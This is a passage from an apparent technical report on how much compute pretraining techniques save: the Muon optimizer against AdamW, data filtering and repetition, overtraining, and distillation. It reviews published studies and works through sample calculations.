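Developers have already used Muon at much larger scales. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon and similar optimizers have begun to replace AdamW. For example, Moonshot AI trained the roughly trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon that limits attention scores to keep training stable.

Kimi K2 shows that Muon can train a very large model stably, and that its extra computation and communication are manageable. Moonshot AI's choice of Muon also suggests that the company, which could run its own tests first, expected a benefit. But measuring Muon's multiplier requires a comparison with an AdamW run that uses the same architecture and data and is tuned equally well. Without that comparison, a strong result could come from better data or architecture, and the finished model would look much the same whether Muon's multiplier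 was 1.0 or 1.5.

Liu and colleagues trained Moonlight with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. The model has 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. It did better than other models trained with similar compute, but this comparison has the same limitation, because those models differed from Moonlight in more than the optimizer.

### Weak baselines and unfinished runs

Many claims of a twofold gain probably come from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers took their baseline from the GPT-3 recipe, which uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that raising this rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Their best rate at 130 million parameters was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 rate.

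The same problem may explain part of the 1.9 multiplier. Liu and colleagues used learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009 for AdamW in models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, while Wen and colleagues got the best results with 0.002 at 1.2 billion and 0.004 to 0.008 at 520 million. This comparison is only suggestive, because the best rate also depends on batch size and data. *Muon* (2025), a study of models with compressed attention and mixture of experts, also reports that Muon needs 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute, but it too gave both optimizers the same kind of settings instead of tuning each separately. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from Essential AI, tested models with up to 4 billion parameters. According to Wen and colleagues, its results imply that AdamW needs only 1.1 to 1.2 times as many tokens as Muon.

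Comparing runs before they finish can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times while the learning rate was falling. Some settings lower the loss quickly at first and then stall. Liu and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on a mixture-of-experts model before the learning rate had fully decayed, which may have favoured Muon.

### Batch size and tokens per parameter

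*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared Adam, Lion, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on small models trained on 1.7 billion tokens. Every optimizer was retuned at every batch size, but the ranking still changed. SOAP was best with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012. At 2 million it fell to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon beat Shampoo by 0.0035 at 512,000 tokens but lost to it by 0.0037 at 2 million.

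Dang and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model in which the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. Plain gradient descent is slow in the gentle directions. Newton's method divides each step by the curvature, so it makes equally fast progress in every direction, but this also magnifies the random noise in the gentle ones. With small batches, the noise can outweigh the faster progress. Large batches reduce the noise and leave fewer steps in which to make progress, so Newton's method does better. Dang and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen even when both methods use the best possible settings.

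Developers usually increase the batch size in larger runs, so a gain that depends on batch size can look like one that depends on compute. Larger batches should help Muon at scale, because both *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* and *Muon* found that its advantage in tokens grows with batch size.

But batch size doesn't explain the disagreement between the two main studies. Wen and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens for their 1.2-billion-parameter models, eight times the size Qiu and colleagues used. If larger batches favour Muon, Wen and colleagues should have found the larger gain.

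The number of tokens per parameter also affects the ranking. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimizer at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and another matrix-based method, Kron, often beat it at 160. They also trained two model sizes at 320 tokens per parameter and concluded that SOAP is better at that ratio, but its lead over Muon was only 0.001 at both sizes, too small to distinguish from chance. Muon was still ahead of AdamW by 0.010 to 0.015.

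A faster optimizer may also change the best ratio of training data to parameters. Qiu and colleagues estimated that the best ratio is 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon, so at equal compute Muon's best model is about 14 percent larger. Their main comparison trained both at 20 tokens per parameter. This is further from Muon's best ratio than from Adam's, so the comparison may slightly understate Muon's gain.

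### The cost of each step

Most of these studies compare optimizers by tokens or by the compute of the model itself, leaving out the optimizer's own calculations. For a square matrix with n rows, Muon's five repetitions take about 30n³ operations per step. Ordinary training takes about 6n² operations per token for the same matrix. With T tokens in a batch, the extra cost is therefore

30n³ / (6n²T) = 5n/T

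Muon's overhead is 2 percent for a matrix with 4,096 rows and a batch of a million tokens, but 64 percent for a matrix with 1,024 rows and a batch of 8,000 tokens. Small experiments can therefore make Muon look much slower than it would be in a large run.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image classifiers. Muon did better in every comparison when the amount of data was equal. But AdamW did better on the language models when training time was equal, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which better code reduces the overhead to less than 10 percent. Even that overhead would cancel most of a 1.1-fold speed-up, but it would leave most of a 1.4-fold speed-up.

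### Newer fits and a decisive test

Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors*, fitted scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models with 270 million to 810 million active parameters. They compared AdamW and standard Muon with MuonMD, a modified version of Muon. MuonMD keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed and learns separate scaling factors for its rows and columns, so the learning rate directly controls how fast the matrix changes direction. It reached AdamW's loss with roughly half the compute, and its advantage held across the range of compute they tested.

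These runs cover only about a tenfold range of compute, which is too little to rule out a slow change in the multiplier. For example, if AdamW's exponent were 0.050 and MuonMD's 0.052, the multiplier would change by only 9 percent over that range. The researchers tuned the main learning rate at the smallest size and used transfer rules for the rest, without checking that the rules hold exactly for their models. The multiplier of about 2 could therefore be somewhat too high or too low.

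It is well established that Muon saves compute over a well-tuned AdamW in models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, at least with the batch sizes common in language-model training. Standard Muon's compute multiplier is probably below 2. Up to that model size, a roughly constant multiplier of 1.3 to 1.5 seems more likely than a rapid decline, because Qiu and colleagues checked their settings at the larger sizes and reproduced the decline by using the wrong rules. These measurements don't clearly support Ramani and Jain's toy model, in which better optimizers improve the exponent.

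Whether Muon's gain lasts in much larger runs is still open, but a fairly small experiment could distinguish the two main predictions. If Muon kept a constant 1.4× speed-up, its loss at 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens would be about 0.026 lower than AdamW's, based on the AdamW curve fitted by Wen and colleagues. Their own extrapolation has Muon's loss 0.002 higher. Random variation between runs is only about 0.003. The experiment would need one well-tuned run with each optimizer, which would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in total, roughly a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP frontier run.

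## Data filtering: a gain that can fade as training grows

Developers can also save compute by choosing better text. Much of their training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam, menus and broken fragments. A filter scores each document and discards the worst. In small training runs, six years of progress in data saved more compute than six years of progress in architectures and optimizers. But filtering leaves less text to train on, so its benefit can shrink as runs grow.

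### Why the benefit depends on the training budget

Suppose a developer filters a pool of 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best 10 percent, or 1 trillion tokens. That is more than enough to train on 0.5 trillion tokens, but to train on 10 trillion, the developer must either repeat the filtered text ten times or add lower-quality text.

Each extra pass, or epoch, teaches the model less. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, describe this with a formula for U unique tokens and r extra epochs:

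effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))]

All the repetitions together are never worth more than R* times the original text. The table is based on the assumptions that R* is 4 and that a filtered token is worth two average tokens from the pool.

| Training budget (tokens) | Epochs of filtered text | Value of filtered text, in fresh pool tokens | Value of unfiltered text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
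| 0.5 trillion | 0.5 | 1.0 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 2.0 |
| 3 trillion | 3 | 5.1 trillion | 3 trillion | 1.7 |
| 10 trillion | 10 | 9.2 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.92 |
| 30 trillion | 30 | 10 trillion | 26 trillion | 0.39 |

Filtering stops helping at about 9 trillion training tokens. If a filtered token were as useful as three average ones, filtering would still help at 10 trillion.

Model size matters too, because poor text can take up capacity that a small model needs for useful text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) illustrates this with a linear model that can store only r independent patterns. The best model keeps the r strongest patterns, and its avoidable error is the sum of the squared strengths of the rest. If two useful patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and a spam pattern has strength 2, a model with room for two patterns learns the spam and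 drops the weaker useful one. The spam does no harm to a model with room for three, because it learns all the patterns.

### Six years of data and recipes

In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers combined seven public model recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025), with seven public text collections from the same years. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a classifier picked from much broader web crawls because it should improve a model. The researchers used training budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each budget.

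They compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, rather than by loss, because the training text varied. For each multiplier, they found the smallest compute budget at which the newer data or recipe matched the older one's score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the multiplier was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes.

Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of 44, but the measured joint gain was a factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15 over the six years. The researchers nevertheless found little interaction between data and recipes in the test scores themselves. The sum of one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

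They list several caveats. They tuned mainly the learning rate, the scores were noisy, and other tests would have given different multipliers. The Pile, a varied collection that includes code and scientific papers, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because OLMES mostly tests knowledge of ordinary English prose. Some recipe improvements may also need larger models or longer texts to show their value.

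The researchers suspect that data quality matters less in large models, which have capacity to spare. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large run would have to repeat it for dozens of epochs, especially since developers train some frontier models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount of data. The researchers also think newer recipes mainly helped by making large runs possible at all, which a multiplier from small runs doesn't capture.

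Their experiment hardly tested the harm from repeating data. By the Chinchilla rule, a 10¹⁹ FLOP run needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion. The multiplier of 12.0 therefore applies where filtering has the least downside. Measuring the gain by test scores may also have inflated the multiplier. Mohri and colleagues report that *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filtering with a quality classifier can improve test scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

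### When no filter is best

Mohri and colleagues studied the opposite situation, with plenty of compute and little text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters. The loosest kept half of the text, the RefinedWeb dataset's rules kept 13 percent, and DCLM-Baseline kept 2 percent. They trained models on each version for many epochs, tuned the weight decay, and measured the loss on three cleaner text collections.

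In models with 15 million parameters, four of the five filters beat the raw text and seemed likely to stay ahead however long training lasted. In models with 330 million or more, the raw text eventually beat all five. DCLM-Baseline left only 14 million tokens, so a further test used 100 million, and raw text still beat it in large enough models.

They then varied the size of the pool. The table shows when a billion-parameter model trained on raw text beat the best result it reached with RefinedWeb text. The last two columns follow from the 6ND rule and the 13 percent of text that the filter keeps.

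| Pool (tokens) | Epochs of raw text needed | Compute (FLOP) | Same number of tokens, in epochs of filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | about 1 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 8 |
| 2 billion | about 3 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 23 |
| 10 billion | about 10 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 77 |

With a pool 15 times larger, the crossover came at 150 times as much compute. Larger models reached the crossover in fewer epochs, while a model with 80 million parameters never reached it on the largest pool.

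Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which contains all of Common Crawl before 2023. They estimated the crossover twice, once with a fixed 600 tokens per parameter and once with a fixed four epochs, and both estimates were near 10³⁰ FLOP.

The agreement is weaker support than it seems because both methods use the same measured crossovers. The methods also imply very different model sizes, roughly 17 trillion parameters for the first and 170 trillion for the second. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one Mohri and colleagues tested, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. They expect filtering to remain important as long as compute is the bottleneck.

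They also added junk to the raw text. Random strings did little harm to the larger models. Adding web pages with their words in random order even helped a model with 330 million parameters after about 11 billion training tokens, probably because a scrambled page still shows which words tend to appear together.

False statements are more dangerous, because they teach the model the wrong answer. Suppose a share p of the relevant text supports the correct answer, and a filter keeps correct text at rate t and wrong text at rate w. In a second simple model from the same paper, filtering then lowers the loss on that answer by

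−ln[p + (1 − p) × w/t]

The researchers found an average of 2.03 web documents per astronomy question that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. If all documents count equally, p is 0.94, and even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.07. A filter that discards correct text more often than wrong text would raise the loss.

### Rankings that change with scale

The ranking of filters can also change as training grows. For *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of Common Crawl text. Changing the data altered both the exponents and the coefficients of the fitted scaling laws, and the curves often crossed. The best dataset also depended on whether compute, model size or the amount of text was the limiting factor.

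The exact crossovers are unreliable, though the evidence that rankings change is stronger. In one comparison of five filters, the fitted loss floors range from 0.05 to 0.50, far below the 1.68 to 2.01 that earlier studies estimated for web text. The reported savings from removing duplicates also conflict. Removing exact duplicates reportedly cuts compute by a factor of 100, and also removing near-duplicates cuts it by another factor of 10. Together these would give a factor of 1,000, but the stated total is 300, so the figures can't all hold at the same scale.

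In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict whether a gain from filtering will last by checking whether the unfiltered training text matches the text used for testing. Filtering can produce a lasting gain when the two differ, because it can correct the mismatch. If they already match, filtering can only speed up learning, since no selection can improve on the unfiltered text in the long run.

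Their experiments with 160-million-parameter models fit this. When the test text had the same mix of sources as the training text, one method for choosing the mix had a clear lead partway through training but lost it by the end. When the test text was web pages from a source missing from the training data, every such method kept a large lead. The best-studied method lowered the loss by 0.20.

That gain fell to 0.14 with 1.1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues emphasise that it remained substantial, but we would expect the decline if larger models are less affected by text that doesn't match the test. A mismatch can therefore keep a gain from fading as training gets longer, even if the gain still shrinks as models get larger.

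### Evidence that filtering keeps paying

DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing filters under equal conditions, produced DCLM-Baseline, a filtered dataset of about 3.8 trillion tokens. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) asked whether such strict filtering is still worthwhile when the remaining text has to be repeated. They compared ten epochs of training on DCLM-Baseline text with one epoch on text from RefinedWeb, the larger pool from which DCLM-Baseline takes the top 10 percent. The comparison closely resembles the example above with a 10-trillion-token budget, except that the larger pool had already been filtered.

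The stricter filter outperformed the looser one at every compute budget, up to 1.9 × 10²² FLOP (a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens). This result depended on tuning, because keeping the weight decay used for fresh text would have understated the stricter filter's benefit. At ten epochs, doubling the weight decay raised the average test score from 0.489 to 0.523, compared with 0.550 for the same amount of fresh DCLM-Baseline text. Fang and colleagues still expect the looser filter to do better once text is much scarcer than compute.

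A German experiment also favours strict filtering. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) selected 28 billion tokens of clear, informative text and compared them with a random sample of German web pages. After 100 billion training tokens, models trained on the filtered text scored 4.89 percentage points higher at 350 million parameters and 5.14 points higher at 1 billion. The smaller model trained on filtered text was still well ahead of its counterpart after 200 billion tokens, or about seven epochs. For models that handle both images and text, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that curated data raised accuracy by 16.7 points at 1 billion parameters, 15.6 at 2 billion and 21.2 at 4 billion.

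A steady lead in test scores doesn't establish a steady compute multiplier, because the compute needed to gain one point can change with scale. These results conflict less with those of Mohri and colleagues than the titles suggest. Fang and colleagues stopped at ten epochs of filtered text and Aynetdinov and colleagues at seven. With Mohri and colleagues' 10-billion-token pool, raw text overtook RefinedWeb only after a billion-parameter model had trained on as many tokens as 77 epochs of the filtered text.

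### Repetition limits and synthetic text

The crossover depends on how much a developer can gain by repeating or rewriting good text. Qin and colleagues measured this in models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. In their fit, the ceiling R* falls as models grow and as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises. The table gives the ceiling at 20 unique tokens per parameter, calculated from their rounded coefficients.

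| Parameters | R* for repeated text | R* for paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

If this holds, a larger model benefits less from repeating filtered text and is harmed less by low-quality text. Both effects favour looser filters as models grow.

Too much repetition can even raise the loss, which a formula with a ceiling doesn't account for. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty that grows faster than linearly with the ratio of model size to unique text. But *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that such rules are poor guides because they keep hyperparameters fixed across scales. According to *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), the best number of repetitions depends mainly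 on the kind of text and only mildly on model size.

Synthetic text could postpone the crossover by adding to the supply of good text. The near-zero value of paraphrases at 7 billion parameters is weak evidence against this, because that value was extrapolated and the paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. Ardalani and colleagues found that mixtures of web and synthetic text beat either kind alone, but that the best mixture changes with compute. Their published coefficients imply that a mixture with two-thirds synthetic questions and answers has the lowest loss at 10²⁰ FLOP, but that one-third gives a lower loss than two-thirds beyond roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

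How much a frontier training run must repeat its data depends on how strict the filter is and how many tokens the run uses per parameter. A 10²⁶ FLOP run with 20 tokens per parameter needs about 18 trillion tokens. RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion of the 240-trillion-token pool, enough to avoid repetition, but the run would need about five epochs of the more strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline. With 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute covers 100 trillion tokens, which is about three epochs of the RefinedWeb-filtered data or 26 of DCLM-Baseline. Developers of runs with that many tokens probably have to loosen their filters or find more good text, so they will save less compute than the strictest filters save in small experiments.

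## Distillation and overtraining: gains concentrated in small models

Small language models have improved quickly, partly through two methods that offer little to a frontier run. Overtraining gives a small model far more text than the compute-optimal split would. Distillation trains it on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Both can improve a model without making it larger. But overtraining uses more training compute than necessary for the performance it reaches, and estimates of the savings from distillation usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

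### What overtraining costs

The Chinchilla formula shows how much extra compute overtraining takes. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a model with one billion parameters, the parameter term is 0.357 regardless of the amount of training text. The data term falls from 0.356 at 20 tokens per parameter to 0.153 at 200 and 0.066 at 2,000.

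A larger model trained on less text can reach the same loss with less compute. At the best balance of model size and text, the parameter term makes up 51 percent of the reducible loss, which determines how large that model is and how much text it needs.

| Tokens per parameter | Loss | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal model with the same loss | Its training compute (FLOP) | Extra compute from overtraining |
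|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.53 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.94 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | × 1.0 |
| 200 | 2.33 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.4 billion parameters | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | × 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.24 | 1.2 × 10²² | 4.2 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10²¹ | × 5.4 |

The last two rows correspond to training compute multipliers of 0.65 and 0.19, so overtraining makes training less compute-efficient. A developer who wanted the best possible model from 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would train a model with about 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens and get a loss of 2.13 instead of 2.24.

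The benefit comes when people use the model. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes. The billion-parameter model in the last row therefore saves 6.4 × 10⁹ FLOP per token compared with the 4.2-billion-parameter one. It took 9.8 × 10²¹ FLOP more to train, so it breaks even after processing about 1.5 trillion tokens in use. At 200 tokens per parameter, the break-even point is about 145 billion tokens. Both break-even points are roughly three-quarters of the number of tokens the model was trained on.

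*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the model size that minimises the total compute for training and running a model at a given loss. For example, a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it, can save 17 percent of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28 percent. The developer has to guess how much the model will be used before training begins.

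Meta went much further with Llama 3 8B, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. By the refitted formula, a compute-optimal 34-billion-parameter model would have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. Llama 3 8B uses less compute per token when it runs, but this makes up for the extra training compute only after about 11 trillion tokens of use, which is plausible for a popular model that anyone can download. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run with the same ratio of tokens to parameters would need about 180 trillion tokens.

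### How predictable overtraining is

An early experiment found that overtraining is easy to predict. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at up to 640 tokens per parameter. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N. If parameters and data have the same exponent, it becomes

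L(C, M) = E + (a M^η + b M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

M changes the height of the curve but not its slope. The extra compute therefore depends only on how many times the ratio exceeds the best one. If it is m times too high, the factor is

[(m^η + m^(−η)) / 2]^(1/η)

With η = 0.178, this gives 1.6 for m = 10 and 5.5 for m = 100, close to the values in the table. So overtraining by a given ratio wastes about the same share of compute in a large model as in a small one.

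Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to five small runs, only one of which was overtrained. The fitted formula accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that used about 300 times as much compute as the five small runs together.

The prediction becomes less accurate at more extreme ratios. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts. With the constants they fitted to all their runs, training at 200 and 2,000 tokens per parameter takes roughly 2 and 7 times the optimal compute, instead of 1.5 and 5.4. None of their curves fitted the longest runs of the smallest model well, so even these factors are uncertain.

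The case for overtraining gets stronger if users run a model several times on the same problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a large model succeeds 40 percent of the time and a model a quarter of its size succeeds 20 percent of the time. The small model can make four attempts with the compute the large model uses for one, and at least one of those four is right 59 percent of the time.

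In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added this effect to the Chinchilla formula and fitted it to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. For a fixed amount of compute per answer, the best models were much smaller and trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The prediction held for new overtrained models. But they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so the result applies only to tasks where someone can pick out the right answer.

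### Are overtrained models fragile?

Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining, for example to make it follow instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that more pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. The researchers fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was the best. Afterwards, it did worse than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 percent on a test of following instructions and about 2 percent on science questions. It performed at the level of the version trained on 1.5 trillion.

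They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to any change in their parameters as training continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, it did more damage the longer the models had trained. They didn't find the problem in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the small model, so the result doesn't show that larger models are less prone to the problem.

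Later work suggests that the learning rate causes much of the damage. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining leaves the model at a sharper minimum, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss more. Fine-tuning then destroys more of what the model learned in pretraining. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning preserved more of the original abilities, even when the models fitted the fine-tuning data equally well.

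Developers may be able to avoid most of the harm from overtraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced it by switching gradually from pretraining text to instructions, and on one set of instructions the most overtrained version of the model gave the best result. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes pretraining instead, using higher peak learning rates or an optimizer designed to find flatter minima.

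Researchers have had a similar disagreement about quantization, which saves memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Earlier studies concluded that quantization does more damage to models trained on more text. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute this in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. In SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, the damage stayed nearly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate fell. They also trained 160-million-parameter models on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, and quantization did about the same damage to all of them after the learning rate had decayed.

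### Learning from a teacher

Overtraining improves a small model by giving it more text. Distillation instead gives it more information about each token. Suppose a training text contains the words "she put the kettle on the stove". In ordinary training, the target for the last word is a probability of 1 for "stove" and 0 for everything else. A teacher might give "stove" 0.6, "hob" 0.2 and "table" 0.1. The small model, called the student, learns to reproduce all of these probabilities by minimising

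−Σ p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. One sentence then shows the student several plausible endings, which it would otherwise have to learn from many separate texts.

A developer can also train the student in the ordinary way on text the teacher has generated, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. This requires no access to the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher can be another company's model. But the text contains only one of the teacher's possible continuations at each token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that students trained only on the teacher's most likely token became overconfident, unlike students trained on the full probabilities.

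### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. In some experiments they varied the student's size and training length with a fixed teacher, and in others they varied the teacher with a fixed student. They used μP to transfer the learning rate across model sizes.

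The teacher's size and training text affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, L_T. The fitted law, based on 697 runs, is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, and L₀ is the loss it would have reached with ordinary training on the same amount of text. N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Everything after L_T measures how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher.

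The law allows for a capacity gap, in which a better teacher produces a worse student. For a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens, the published constants give a loss of 2.452 when the teacher's loss is 2.2 (about 2.4 billion parameters at 20 training tokens per parameter). When the teacher's loss is 2.0, which takes about 7.75 billion parameters, the student's loss rises to 2.468, still below the 2.484 from ordinary training.

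Busbridge and colleagues reproduced the gap in a simple mathematical model. As the teacher grows, it puts some of its limited total weight on patterns the student cannot represent, which leaves less for the patterns the student could have learned. The student copies these reduced weights and does worse. The gap therefore depends on what each model can learn, and a teacher can become too good for its student by training longer as well as by being larger.

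### Who pays for the teacher?

The compute multiplier of distillation depends on how much of the teacher's compute the developer counts. The table covers a one-billion-parameter student and the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher trained on 155 billion tokens. It uses the published scaling laws, the 6ND rule for training compute, and 2N operations per token for running the teacher.

| Student's training tokens | Tokens needed in ordinary training | Multiplier, teacher free | Multiplier, teacher shared by 100 students | Multiplier, teacher charged in full |
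|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 58 billion | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| 200 billion | 330 billion | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 2 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Even when the teacher's compute isn't counted, the gain shrinks as the student trains for longer. With only 20 billion tokens, the teacher's probabilities supply information that the student hasn't yet learned from the text. With 2 trillion, the student has learned nearly everything it can hold, and with much more text, imitating this teacher does worse than learning from the text directly. The fitted law has an error of about 1 percent of the loss, as large as the whole difference in the second row, so the 1.7 is much less certain than the 2.9.

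If 100 students share the teacher, each accounts for a hundredth of the compute used to train the teacher and run it over the text. All the students must then train on the same text, and the developer has to store the teacher's probabilities. Storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens would save space, but Busbridge and colleagues found that this made students worse unless they also learned from the actual next token.

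The last column counts all the compute, including the teacher's training, toward a single student. Training the teacher took 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 60 times the compute used to train the student in the first row. A smaller teacher would waste less, but Busbridge and colleagues found that even with the best choice of teacher, distillation did no better than ordinary training with the same total compute.

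Even if the teacher already exists, running it over the student's text takes 2.6 times as much compute as training the student, which would reduce the multiplier in the first row from 2.9 to 0.8. A smaller, heavily overtrained teacher is much better for this purpose. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute for running the teacher but not for training it, distillation beat ordinary training at moderate budgets. However, their calculation chose teachers trained on 10¹⁷ tokens, the highest number it allowed. No text collection comes close to that size, so the real savings would be smaller.

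The compute savings from distillation depend on whether the original model's training is counted. Epoch AI's newsletter uses the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, an early language model, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. The multiplier is more than 30 if only DistilBERT's own training is counted, but including BERT's training brings the total to 103 percent of BERT's compute, for a slightly worse model.

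Distillation can also help large students. Busbridge and colleagues found that the budget at which ordinary training catches up rises with the student's size. In one comparison, distillation needed about three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training for a 500-million-parameter student and about half for a 10-billion-parameter one. The paper labels these figures as including the teacher's training, but that contradicts its finding that distillation never saves compute when the teacher's training is counted. The gains are concentrated in small models because those are the ones with better teachers available.

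### Teachers for the largest model

A developer training the best model so far has no stronger model to distill from. If the developer trained a larger teacher first, training that teacher would be the frontier run, and its compute would count toward the total.

A weaker teacher can still help a little. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, students larger than their teachers sometimes reached a lower loss than their teachers. With enough training text, though, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's, because the student had learned to copy the teacher's mistakes too. Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with distillation and then switching to ordinary training, which might save compute early on without limiting the final model, but they did not test this.

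Self-distillation, in which the teacher is no better than the student, looks less promising for pretraining. If a billion-parameter student trains on 20 billion tokens with an identical, ordinarily trained model as its teacher, the fitted law gives the student a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.37 without a teacher. The difference is close to the law's margin of error, but there is no sign of a gain.

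A model can act as its own stronger teacher by using more compute per answer. If it solves a hard problem in 10 percent of attempts, 20 attempts will include at least one correct solution 88 percent of the time. When a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, the developer can keep the correct solutions and train the next model to produce them on the first attempt. This could work at the frontier as well as in small models, but a fair multiplier would also count the compute used for the discarded attempts.

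Synthetic text is another partial exception. A weaker model can turn a difficult article into questions and answers without prior knowledge of the subject, because the article supplies it. A frontier model could learn from these questions and answers, although the easier format may help it less than it helps a small model.

### How fast are small models improving?

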